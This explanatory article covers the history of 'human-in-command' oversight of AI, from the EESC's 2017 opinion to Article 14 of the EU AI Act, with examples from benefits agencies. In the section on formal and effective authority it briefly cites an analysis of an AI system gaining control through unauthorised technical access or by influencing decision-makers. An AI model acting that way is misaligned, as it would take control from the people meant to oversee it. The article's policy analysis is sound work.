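# Human-in-command and proposals to reserve critical societal functions for human decision-makers

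## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human in command?

Human-in-command is the principle that people should decide whether, when and how to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and should monitor its wider effects on society. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union, took up the phrase in 2017 in its statement *Artificial Intelligence*, which called for people to command the "if, when and how" of AI. The more familiar idea of a human in the loop is narrower, since it gives a person a role in operating a system that somebody has already chosen to use. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 build on the wider idea and would keep whole functions of the state, the economy and infrastructure under human authority, including functions that a machine could perform well.

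### The expert group's definitions

The usual definitions come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission and presented its guidelines for trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. Human agency and oversight heads the list of seven requirements in the European Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group named three approaches to achieving it. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web page that reprints the group's wording, gives them in this form:

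Human-in-the-loop is the capability for human intervention "in every decision cycle of the system".

Human-on-the-loop is the capability for human intervention during the system's design cycle, together with monitoring of its operation.

Human-in-command means that people can oversee everything an AI system does, as well as its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it "in any particular situation". They may decide not to use it, or set how much discretion they keep while using it.

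The group wrote that human intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and it did not treat the human in the loop as an ideal that the other arrangements fall short of. For example, a filter that screens card payments has a fraction of a second for each one, and a person who tried to intervene would only delay the payments.

The expert group also referred to a capability to intervene, which is weaker than a duty to approve. Later usage has shifted. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, for example, describes the human in the loop as someone who may need to approve each decision before anyone acts on it. An official who can open any of ten thousand files but opens only forty satisfies the expert group's wording but not the New Zealand one.

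The definition of human-in-command is also loose. It covers both a caseworker who sets the software aside for one unusual file and a minister who refuses to let it into the department, since each has decided not to use it in a particular situation. These are very different powers, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion about human control of AI.

### Who approves the decision, and who assigns the work

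It helps to ask who approves this decision, and to ask separately who decides whether a machine should do this kind of work.

A decision-level rule requires a human to review or approve individual AI-assisted decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one such rule. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to disregard it in any particular situation, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article assumes the system is already in use and leaves the decision about whether it should do that work to someone else.

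A reserved function is a whole task of government, the economy or infrastructure in which final authority must stay with people. A working model is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food aid in the United States. Federal law requires states to use civil servants hired on merit to interview applicants, determine who is eligible and set the level of benefits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the programme, reports systemic failures where states gave parts of this work to private contractors and other outside staff. The concern there was outsourcing rather than AI, but the law still specifies who must do the work.

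An agency can follow either kind of rule without following the other. Reserving a function for humans need not mean that a person handles every case. In Illinois, a software robot processes a household's periodic report on its own when nothing has changed and passes any other report to a civil servant, according to USDA's memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025). An agency could also obey a strict decision-level rule, with a human signature on every file, while software ranked the files, chose the evidence and wrote the reasons.

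### Formal and effective authority

That last agency lacks what economists call real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. ("Effective authority" is the more common term in writing on AI.) A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but they argued that she will not do so when the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because she would probably pick something worse.

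In their model, the superior learns enough to judge for herself with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If she is informed, she chooses. If only he is informed, his proposal goes through, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose she has formal authority over every file but time to study only one in ten, while he knows nine in ten. She then decides 10% of the files herself and accepts his proposal on 81%. On the other 9%, neither knows enough to act.

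Whether she should mind depends on how closely their aims agree. Her expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the effort of her own study. B is the value to her of her preferred option, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect when the subordinate gets his way. When α is close to 1, she loses almost nothing by rubber-stamping his choices, and doing so is a sensible way to run an office, but when α is low, she gives up things she cares about. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and an AI system that produces thousands of recommendations creates both.

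Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates with careers and preferences. When the subordinate is software, *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) locates control in whoever sets the software's objective, the actions open to it and the data it relies on. In a benefits office, that might be a contractor's configuration team, which does not appear on any organisation chart. The argument assumes that the software does not pursue goals of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, allows for a system gaining control by having technical access beyond what anyone authorised, or by influencing the person who holds the right to decide.

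For human approval to carry weight, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) asks that the approver be able to inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation in practice or escalate it. The approver also needs enough time. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) describes a hybrid arrangement in which an automated default takes effect unless a person vetoes it within a short window, and notes that a veto gives little effective voice if its holder cannot use it with the information available.

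Staff can have formal authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to use it, as in Poland's employment offices. From 2014 to 2019, the offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

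### A benefits agency in three steps

An agency that pays benefits to poor households might first automate its letters, some years later its eligibility decisions, and finally the drafting of its own rules. Real agencies have at least partly automated each of these tasks.

A decision-level rule for automated letters would have a caseworker read each one before it goes out, or at least give someone the means to stop it. A reserved function would require very little for most letters, since nobody's entitlement depends on who typed a reminder. But some letters convey decisions. In Texas, according to USDA, a bot compares eligibility files with official death records. When it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case and triggers a notice of adverse action, the formal warning that benefits will fall or stop. A living person whom the records list as dead could lose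 benefits this way. An agency that had reserved the power to cut benefits for humans would have to catch this case when it automated letters, long before it considered itself to be automating eligibility.

At the second step, the software assesses the claims. Under a decision-level rule, a caseworker reviews each proposed refusal and can reverse it. If eligibility is a reserved function, a caseworker's signature is not enough. The agency must show that people set the criteria, decide which cases software may clear without them, and can take the work back. Georgia stays close to this standard. Its bot may "prepare, but not certify" certain renewals, and a civil servant reviews the file and recertifies the household. A state that wants to go beyond the uses of automation USDA already lists, for instance to machine learning, must first get federal approval and must explain how the change would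 affect its civil servants' duties.

Michigan's AI tool, MiCARA, checks food-aid cases for errors before approval. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, by Suzanne Blake in Newsweek, reports that the tool made 17,500 checks in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. The state says the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". There is no reason to doubt this as a claim about formal authority, but effective authority is harder to judge because officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags cases that contain no errors.

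Financial incentives can also make overrides rare, even if nobody forbids them. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to cover between 5% and 15% of benefit costs. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. One of Blake's interviewees points out that the main rate leaves out people who qualified and got nothing. A specialist who approves a flagged case may therefore cost the state money, while one who wrongly turns a family away does not raise the rate that determines the penalty.

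A South African case challenged an automated system for vetting grant applicants, beyond any single refusal. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, discusses a High Court finding that the automated vetting for the country's Social Relief of Distress grant was unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed. A person reviewing refusals one at a time could have corrected many of them and left the vetting in place.

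At the third step, the agency has software draft the rules on what counts as income, who belongs to a household and how long a newcomer must wait. The US Department of Transportation has tried something close to this. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Its general counsel thought a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee concluded that the job would be to "proofread this machine product". According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that can pick out regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents.

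A decision-level rule is easy to satisfy here, because an official only has to read and sign the draft once, and the drafted policy then governs every claim the agency handles. Reserving the function would require people to settle the policy, including which alternatives to consider, before the software drafted the wording. The third step also affects the second, because caseworkers who still review every refusal by hand would now be applying definitions of income and household that no person had worked out. Even a faultless review would only apply those definitions more accurately.

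### Why reserve a function, and why not

People give different kinds of reasons for reserving functions for humans. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) appeal to accountability and legitimacy. They argue for a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions for which a human must answer, however capable the software becomes. In their view, someone must bear responsibility for a use of public power, and the public must be able to punish, remove or overrule that person. The authority must also trace back through an unbroken chain to the people it governs. They explicitly say that their argument does not assume human judgement is better.

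Safety is a more practical reason, because a person who checks an action before it becomes irreversible may catch an error that would otherwise spread through every case at once. Others fear gradual disempowerment, in which people keep their formal rights but lose influence over society through many small handovers to AI, each reasonable by itself.

However, reserving a function for people requires staff, which adds cost and slows decisions. ProPublica reports that one federal transport official told a panel that many people see humans as a "choke point". Adding people can also make decisions worse. The EDPS warns against assuming that a person and a machine together outperform either alone, since human delay and bias may combine with the machine's inflexibility. Even Engin and colleagues accept that a government fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve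 people's lives.

Better AI weakens some reasons for reserving decisions for humans more than others. If software comes to make fewer mistakes than caseworkers do, the safety argument becomes much weaker, and some families will be wrongly refused because the decision was reserved for a human. The accountability argument is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes. The worry about long-run influence may even grow, since people are most willing to hand over the work that machines do well.

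## What did the European Economic and Social Committee propose in 2017?

In 2017 the EESC proposed that the EU take a human-in-command approach to AI, in which people keep control of machines at all times. This was one recommendation in a nine-page opinion that also covered jobs, schooling, liability and weapons. The opinion did not make clear how far human control should extend. On a narrow reading, people must be able to stop or correct any machine. Catelijne Muller, the Dutch member who led the work, interpreted it more broadly to mean that people also decide what machines do.

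### The Committee and the vote

The EESC dates from 1957 and has 329 members today. According to the EESC's *Members & Groups*, national governments nominate them and the Council of the EU appoints them. They sit in three groups, for employers, workers and civil society organisations, and the third includes farmers, consumers and the professions. The Committee sends opinions to the European Commission, the Council and the European Parliament, but EuroMed Rights' *The European Economic and Social Committee* notes that these are non-binding.

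This was an own-initiative opinion, which the Committee decided in September 2016 to write without being asked. Muller, from the Workers' Group, was the rapporteur, the member responsible for the draft. On the day of the debate, Robohub's *Livestream committee to take stance in the European debate on artificial intelligence* (2017) predicted conflicting views, especially on legal personality for robots. The full assembly still adopted the opinion by a wide margin on 31 May 2017, with 159 votes to 3 and 14 abstentions, according to the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish edition of the opinion in the EU's Official Journal.

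### Control over the machine

The principle is in paragraph 1.6, among the opening recommendations. In the English wording of a later position paper (EESC, 2019), AI development should be responsible, safe and useful, while "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times".

The language versions differ slightly on what people must retain. The EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the Dutch text that the Committee's single-market section approved on 4 May, calls for people to keep control in paragraph 1.6 but only for them to be able to keep it in paragraph 3.42. The Polish edition uses the weaker wording in both places. This may only be a translator's habit, but an engineer who could override a power station's control software, and hasn't looked at it for a year, would satisfy only the weaker wording.

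In February 2017 the European Parliament's resolution to the Commission, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, had already called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times".

The opinion returns to the principle in its chapter on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Paragraph 3.41 cites Stephen Hawking's view that general AI, which could do any intellectual task a person can, would mean the end of humanity because it would improve itself faster than people could follow. Some experts therefore wanted a kill switch or a reset button. In paragraph 3.42, the Committee responded by calling for a human-in-command approach, in nearly the same words as paragraph 1.6. It added that the discussion of superintelligence was important but was overshadowing the debate about AI already in use, a complaint it also made in paragraph 1.3.

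The phrase "human-in-command" occurs four times in the opinion. Two of those concern workers and their jobs, so paragraph 3.42 is the only place in the body of the text where the EESC stated the principle generally. The headline recommendation therefore looks like a summary of the chapter on machines running out of control, a subject the Committee thought was getting too much attention. This favours the narrow reading, since the main concern with such a machine is whether somebody can still switch it off. However, the Committee was also worried about mortgages, and a kill switch does not help a person whose application is turned down by a system working as intended.

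### Muller's "if, when and how"

The wider reading of human-in-command, that people should command the "if, when and how" of AI, comes from Muller's explanation of the opinion in the EESC press release. Those words do not appear in the opinion that the assembly voted on. Muller said people should decide which tasks to transfer to AI, such as certain jobs, care or medical decisions, and whether to accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy.

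Suppose a hospital buys software that diagnoses cancer. On the narrow reading, its doctors must be able to overrule the software and turn it off. On Muller's reading, people may also decide that a machine should not make such a diagnosis at all, even if it is right more often than the doctors. The narrow reading largely applies to engineers and the staff who supervise the system, while Muller's requires a political decision. Her "us" does not specify who would make that decision. It could be a parliament, the hospital's board, the medical profession or the patient, and they might well disagree.

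Muller used the phrase differently in June 2018. Solal (2018) reports in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* that she suggested people should take high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could take other decisions as long as a human could explain its reasons, and she wanted a human "in command" to meet this requirement. A bank could meet it by explaining every loan its software refused, even if nobody had decided whether software should refuse loans. Her suggestion about high-risk decisions is closer to what she had meant by "if, when and how" a year earlier.

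The EESC's *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) later explained human-in-command broadly, as keeping open the option of not accepting a given type or use of AI at all.

### Which decisions may go to a machine

The best support in the 2017 text for the wide reading is paragraph 3.12, in the chapter on transparency. In the preceding paragraphs, the Committee discussed AI in policing, mortgage lending and insurance, and pointed out that some systems reach decisions in ways even their makers can no longer follow. It therefore wanted systems whose workings people can understand, check and explain afterwards. It also wanted someone to determine which decision-making processes people can and cannot entrust to AI, and when human intervention is desirable or mandatory.

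That sentence leaves room both for reserved functions, in its first half, and for decision-level rules, in its second.

In paragraph 3.12, the Committee did not specify who should determine which decisions to withhold from AI. It was more specific about safety requirements, which it wanted policymakers, AI and safety specialists, companies and civil society organisations to set together (paragraph 3.8). It also left the question of which decisions to withhold out of the recommendations at the front, the part a busy official was most likely to read.

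In the chapter on government and democracy, the Committee expressed alarm about filter bubbles, fake news and the use of algorithms to sway voters, but it also urged the EU and national governments to use AI to involve citizens in policy and make public decision-making more transparent. It did not identify any power that officials should keep. Elsewhere it listed a better justice system among the possible benefits of AI, without discussing what judges should continue to do themselves. By September 2021 Muller was more wary, asking in the EESC's *AI in Europe* whether people were really ready to let AI replace human decisions in law enforcement and the judiciary.

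The European Parliament had already called for a more specific rule, under which surgical robots would work under "supervised autonomy" and a human surgeon would always plan the treatment at the outset and make the final decision to carry it out. The Committee came closest to such a rule when it backed the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its position on the ban is not fully consistent, since the recommendation supports the call outright while paragraph 3.39 also describes a ban as something to examine and consider seriously.

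### Command at work

The chapters on work and education, paragraphs 3.24 to 3.27, add detail to the wide reading. In paragraph 3.24, the EESC argued that governments and the social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions) can shape how AI develops and how workplaces use it, and that they should do so. It said they should consider what AI can do, what people are good at (such as creativity, empathy and working together), and what we want people to keep doing.

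The last of these is the most useful for reserving a function for people, because it applies even if machines become better than people at the work. A society can want people to keep teaching small children or sitting with the dying without claiming that a machine would do it badly. The Committee did not discuss what a society might give up by acting on that preference.

In paragraph 3.25, the Committee preferred AI that works alongside people to AI that replaces them. It said workers should help develop such systems, so that the systems are usable and workers keep enough autonomy and control, as well as satisfaction and pleasure in their jobs. It put "human-in-command" in brackets after "control" both here and in paragraph 3.27, where it called for everyone to learn from an early age how to work with AI, with particular attention to ethics and privacy. In paragraph 3.26, it said that not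 everyone can or wants to become a programmer, so public money should also go to skills that AI does not threaten and to tasks that we would like people to keep.

In these two passages, the individual worker is in command of her own job. A nurse has this kind of control if she helped design the software that plans her shifts and can depart from its plan, even if she had no part in the decision to buy it. Society's choice can also conflict with the worker's, since a parliament might decide that machines should take over work that people want to keep doing. Workers who help design a system have a say in how it operates but cannot veto its introduction.

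The Committee recognised that workers' position could deteriorate without any formal decision. In paragraph 3.23 it observed that algorithms were already allocating work with no human involved, and warned that people who rely on AI may lose important skills.

### No legal personality for AI

The Committee was firmest on liability, rejecting any form of legal personality for robots or AI (paragraph 3.33). The European Parliament's resolution had asked the Commission to examine, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for repairing the damage they cause.

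Its main argument was that making the robot liable would give its maker less reason to take care. Liability law makes people careful because those who make a dangerous product expect to pay for the harm it does. Economists call the temptation to take risks when somebody else bears the cost moral hazard. Suppose that better sensors costing €20,000 would prevent an accident that would otherwise do €100,000 of damage. A maker who has to pay for the damage buys the sensors. If the robot alone is liable, and the maker has given it a fund of €10,000, the accident costs the maker only €10,000, so leaving the sensors out is cheaper and the victims bear most of the loss.

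The European Parliament had partly anticipated this. It listed electronic personality alongside compulsory insurance and compensation funds, and insurers could restore some of the incentive to take care by charging careless makers more. It also accepted that, at least for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". So the Parliament and the Committee disagreed mainly about whether electronic personality deserved study.

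The Committee also rejected the comparison with limited companies, because a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. This claim is too strong, since limited liability exists so that shareholders do not have to pay a company's debts. A more accurate argument is that people run a company, and a court can ban them from running another or send them to prison, whereas a robot with legal personality might have no one in that position.

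Paragraph 3.33 supports the human-in-command principle without mentioning it. People who are held responsible for what a machine does have a reason to use their authority over it. If the machine is held responsible instead, they can formally keep that authority but stop paying attention.

### Signs of major change

In the last part of the opinion, the Committee accepted that nobody could yet foresee the full effects of AI, and it wanted people to watch for what it called game-changers. The technical examples in paragraph 5.2 are striking leaps in AI's abilities that might signal general AI. The social examples include heavy job losses with no replacement jobs in sight, unsafe situations, system failures and unexpected international developments.

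The EESC proposed that policymakers, industry, unions, consumers, academics and others track these developments together, so that they could respond in time with policy, legislation, self-regulation or negotiation between employers and workers. This fits the wide reading, because people cannot decide whether and when to use AI unless they know how it affects them. But the EESC set no thresholds. It did not specify how many lost jobs would count as heavy losses, or what anyone would have to do once they occurred, so a government could see all of these signs and carry on as before.

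### What the opinion lacked

The 2017 opinion stated that some decisions may be unsuitable for AI, but it did not list them. A minister who wanted to apply the principle could not tell from the opinion whether these decisions included refusing a benefit, granting parole or setting an interest rate.

The opinion also had no procedure for deciding such cases. It did propose ways to test AI, including new standards for verifying and checking systems, and European certificates and labels. These would show whether a system is safe and whether people can understand it, but not whether it should be used to make a particular decision. For example, software for deciding parole could pass every test, and people might still want a parole board to decide.

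The Committee also did not propose anyone to enforce the human-in-command principle. It named no authority that could order an agency to take work back from a machine, and no court where citizens could complain that the work had been handed over without a proper decision. It offered to help review EU law, where up to 39 regulations, directives and other texts might need changing. That review was to cover the effects of robotics and AI in six fields, including transport, health and energy, but the Committee did not ask for it to produce a rule on human command.

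The Committee could not have made the opinion binding. It could have listed functions to reserve for humans, which other institutions could then have debated. But employers and unions would probably have found a list much harder to agree on than the principle that humans should stay in control, which few people will vote against, at least until someone specifies what they would have to stop automating.

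## What became of the principle after 2017?

After 2017 the human-in-command principle spread from the EESC to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the EU's expert group on AI and UNESCO, and the EU then wrote part of it into law in the AI Act. That part mostly concerns how people supervise a system once it is running. EU law addresses Muller's wider question, whether to use AI for a task at all, mainly through a short list of banned practices. The documents differ on who is in command and of what, and none of those before the AI Act was legally binding.

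### Workers who take orders from software

The EESC returned to AI in September 2018 with an opinion on jobs, which its assembly adopted by 183 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. It wanted the principle to take practical effect in all circumstances, including at work. *L'intelligenza artificiale* (EESC, 2018), the Italian edition of the opinion, adds that a human being must never become someone who merely carries out a machine's instructions. The Committee thought it unethical for an AI system to dictate a worker's tasks, methods and deadlines. It suspected that some employers already allowed this, and pointed to press reports about logistics centres where algorithms set the tasks and measured performance in real time.

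A warehouse worker may have a red button that stops every robot on the floor, so people control the machines. Her employer may have decided after long discussion to buy the software, so people also chose if, when and how to use it. She still gets every instruction from a headset, with a time limit. Neither reading of the 2017 opinion quite covers this case. The Committee added a concern with who gives orders to whom.

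The rule is hard to apply, though. Bus drivers kept to timetables long before AI, and a courier who follows a satnav takes instructions from a machine with little loss of dignity. The Committee seems to have objected to software that sets the task, the method and the deadline together. Taken literally, even this narrower rule would exclude much app-based delivery work.

The 2018 opinion also went further than its predecessor towards the wide reading. The Committee asked for broader public deliberation on the role society wants to give AI. It wanted those who introduce AI within firms to define clearly which tasks and responsibilities would stay with workers, which amounts to a small reserved function in each workplace. It also suggested a European observatory to monitor how companies and others applied the Commission's planned ethics guidelines. But the guidelines would be voluntary, so the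 observatory would have had little to enforce.

### The ILO's "final decisions"

The ILO's Global Commission on the Future of Work, co-chaired by South African president Cyril Ramaphosa and Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, published *Work for a brighter future* in January 2019. The report recommended a human-in-command approach to ensure that "the final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings".

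The ILO wording is much narrower than the EESC's principle because it covers only work. It is stricter about work, however, because it requires people to make the decision, whereas they can retain control over a machine without doing anything.

However, the principle requires only that a human take the final decision. If software ranks 200 warehouse staff by speed and proposes dismissing the slowest ten, a manager meets that requirement by signing the letters. Whoever chose speed as the measure has more influence over the dismissals than the manager does, and the staff have none. The commission dealt with part of this problem separately, by recommending that workers and managers negotiate the design of work and that governments regulate how employers use data and algorithms.

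The phrase "decisions affecting work" is also very broad. Assigning one parcel to one courier affects work, and a delivery platform may do so thousands of times an hour. The commission presumably had hiring, pay and dismissal in mind, but its recommendation doesn't list them. On a broad reading, the decision to buy the software affects work more than any of these, so a human would have to make that decision too. This would restore Muller's "if", the human decision about whether to use the software at all.

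The commission's recommendations to governments, employers and unions were not binding, and the co-chairs warned in their preface that some members might not agree with every proposal.

### One of three methods of oversight

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published for consultation in December 2018, does not use the phrase "human-in-command". Muller was one of the group's 52 members. The draft listed ten requirements alphabetically, with human oversight fourth, under the heading "Governance of AI Autonomy". A checklist at the end included questions for developers about whether they had provided a stop button and whether people could take control at each stage if necessary.

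The draft nevertheless included several parts of the wide reading. Under the principle of autonomy, people would have a right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, and to opt out or withdraw. A footnote extended this to the workplace, where people should be able to decide "individually and collectively" how AI systems operate. The group also listed uses of AI that might conflict with fundamental rights, including identifying people without their consent, scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. Its members could not agree on how worrying these uses were, and asked the public for comments.

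The group received more than 500 comments. In its final guidelines of April 2019, it cut the requirements to seven and listed human agency and oversight first. The guidelines now mentioned human-in-command by name, with the broad definition already described, but as one of three approaches that an organisation can use to achieve oversight, according to the European Commission's summary.

Presenting human-in-command as an alternative to the other two approaches weakened the idea somewhat. Human-in-command includes deciding whether to use a system at all, whereas the other two are only ways of running a system that somebody has already chosen.

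The guidelines were not binding either. After a trial period, the group turned them into a checklist that developers and users of AI could fill in for themselves, and published it in July 2020.

### The Committee settles for oversight

In a position paper of January 2019, the EESC itself had already reduced human-in-command to control over machines. The paper did not mention "if, when and how", although it did refer to skills that AI "will not or should not acquire". The EESC's next full opinion, *Human-centric artificial intelligence*, responded to the Commission's plans for building on the guidelines and was adopted in October 2019 by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. It supported human oversight of machines and said that previous EESC opinions had done the same, but its main text does not use the phrase "human-in-command".

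By then the Committee's demands were more practical. People had to remain free to decide differently from the AI system. Workers should learn to stop a machine in an emergency, and employers should consult them before introducing systems that would change their work. The Committee also wanted to know which problems needed legislation with penalties, and it regretted that the Commission had not yet proposed specific measures on consumer rights, safety and liability.

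So the Committee itself had begun to put less emphasis on human command and to ask for more legislation. It returned to the wide reading of the principle in its 2020 opinion on the Commission's white paper, which again kept open the option of refusing a type of AI altogether. But the older vocabulary has not really returned. In its summary of an opinion on working conditions from March 2026, the EESC (2026) refers to "the principle of human control" and to involving workers early.

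### UNESCO and the decision to cede control

UNESCO's member states came closest to Muller's version in November 2021, when they adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They accepted that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works better, but agreed that humans must decide whether to cede control in limited contexts and that responsibility for the result can never pass to the machine. They also agreed that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI.

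The Recommendation also treats human oversight as something the public can exercise collectively, as well as something done by individuals monitoring a system. This partly answers the question of who "us" was in Muller's statement. The Recommendation is legally weak, however, because it only asks states to act and to report on what they have done, and no court can strike down a government's use of AI for ignoring it. The phrase "as a rule" also leaves room for exceptions, which armies and hospitals would probably claim.

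### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty under Article 14. These systems include AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these eight areas can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

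For the benefits agency described earlier, Article 14 would cover software that assesses claims, but probably not software that only sorts the post. Software that drafts the agency's rules is not on the list, even though those rules govern every claim.

The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, the organisation that uses it, must then assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do the job. In proportion to the risk, these overseers must be able to:

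- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

The overseer must be able to do all of these things, but with one exception, Article 14 does not require her to do any of them in a given case. Whether human review works in practice is a separate question.

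The exception is remote biometric identification, for example software that compares faces on station cameras with a list of missing persons. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). But their errors are rarely independent, because a stranger who looks very like the missing person will tend to fool both reviewers. In the worst case, where they always make the same mistakes, both will still accept 20%, and the second reviewer will add work without catching any false matches the first one missed.

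The two-person rule also has a large gap, because police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities are the most likely to want the software.

### A duty that does not apply yet

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a package known as the digital omnibus, and the European Parliament adopted the AI part in June 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resulting regulation moved the Annex III date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is August 2028. The European Parliament also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according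 to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

According to Mills, the delay did not change the content of the human oversight duties for Annex III systems. But as of December 2026, no company or agency in the EU has to comply with Article 14 yet. If the new date holds, ten and a half years will have passed between the EESC's vote and the first enforceable version of any of its proposals for supervising these systems.

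The omnibus also has critics on the other side. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has long thought that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only bought itself time.

### Was the principle diluted?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act arguably assumes that the choice to use a system has already been made. A benefits agency could buy software that meets every requirement, use it to assess eligibility, and put well-trained staff in charge of it. No minister, parliament or claimant would have had to decide that software should assess eligibility.

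One of the powers in Article 14 resembles human-in-command, because the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation. The expert group used very similar words in 2019, but its definition was broad enough to include a minister. The Act gives the power only to the person the deployer assigns to oversee one system, who can decline to use it for an individual case but can't end the office's use of it.

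Other articles of the AI Act are a little more relevant to whether to delegate a task at all. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using most high-risk systems in the Annex III areas. The assessment might persuade an agency to drop its plans, but the agency has no duty to consider leaving the work to people. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The EESC had also asked for consultation, but the Act leaves that to other EU and national laws.

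The Act may even make some collective refusals harder. As a single-market law, it aims in part to stop member states from restricting the sale and use of AI in ways it does not allow. A national parliament can still keep AI out of its own ministries and protect workers more strongly than the Act does. But if it banned all insurers in the country from using AI to set life insurance premiums, a use the Act lists as high-risk but permits, it could well face a legal challenge. On this view, the political decision that Muller wanted is now made at EU level, and the EU has allowed most uses, with conditions.

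The best evidence against the charge of dilution is that the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The bans in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025, include social scoring, harmful manipulation, building face databases by scraping images from the internet, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Elected politicians debated these bans and voted for them, so they are collective decisions not to use AI, which is what "if" meant in 2017. Several also resemble the concerns that the expert group could not agree on in its 2018 draft.

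Most of the bans, however, do not reserve anything for people. Social scoring, for example, is banned because nobody should do it. A few bans do leave a judgement to people and keep AI out of it or in a supporting role, which is close to what a reserved function would look like. A manager may notice that an employee looks unhappy, but may not use software to detect it. The police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone, but they may use it to support a human assessment already based on objective facts.

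Article 5 can also be revised. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing, a procedure the EESC never proposed. Politicians have already used the omnibus to extend the list. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, the 2026 changes expand the restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material. These are again things no one should do, with or without AI.

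The other argument against the charge is that a vague principle became duties with penalties. No company was ever fined for ignoring an EESC opinion, but the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking the bans, and up to €15 million or 3% for failing in the duties on high-risk systems. For large companies the higher figure applies. A regulator can also test whether a stop button works, but could not have tested whether "people retain control over these machines at all times".

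Whether anything was lost therefore depends on the starting point. The recommendation that the EESC's assembly adopted in 2017 was about keeping control of machines, and the AI Act gives that much more substance than the Committee did. Muller's "if, when and how" fared worse, as did the Committee's request that somebody determine which decisions people should not entrust to AI. The EU answered that request for a handful of practices and, for the rest, addressed only how to supervise the machine. Drafters may have found supervision easier to write down, since engineers can build a stop button and lawyers can describe one, whereas ministries would have argued over a list of tasks reserved for humans.

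### The Manchester Compact

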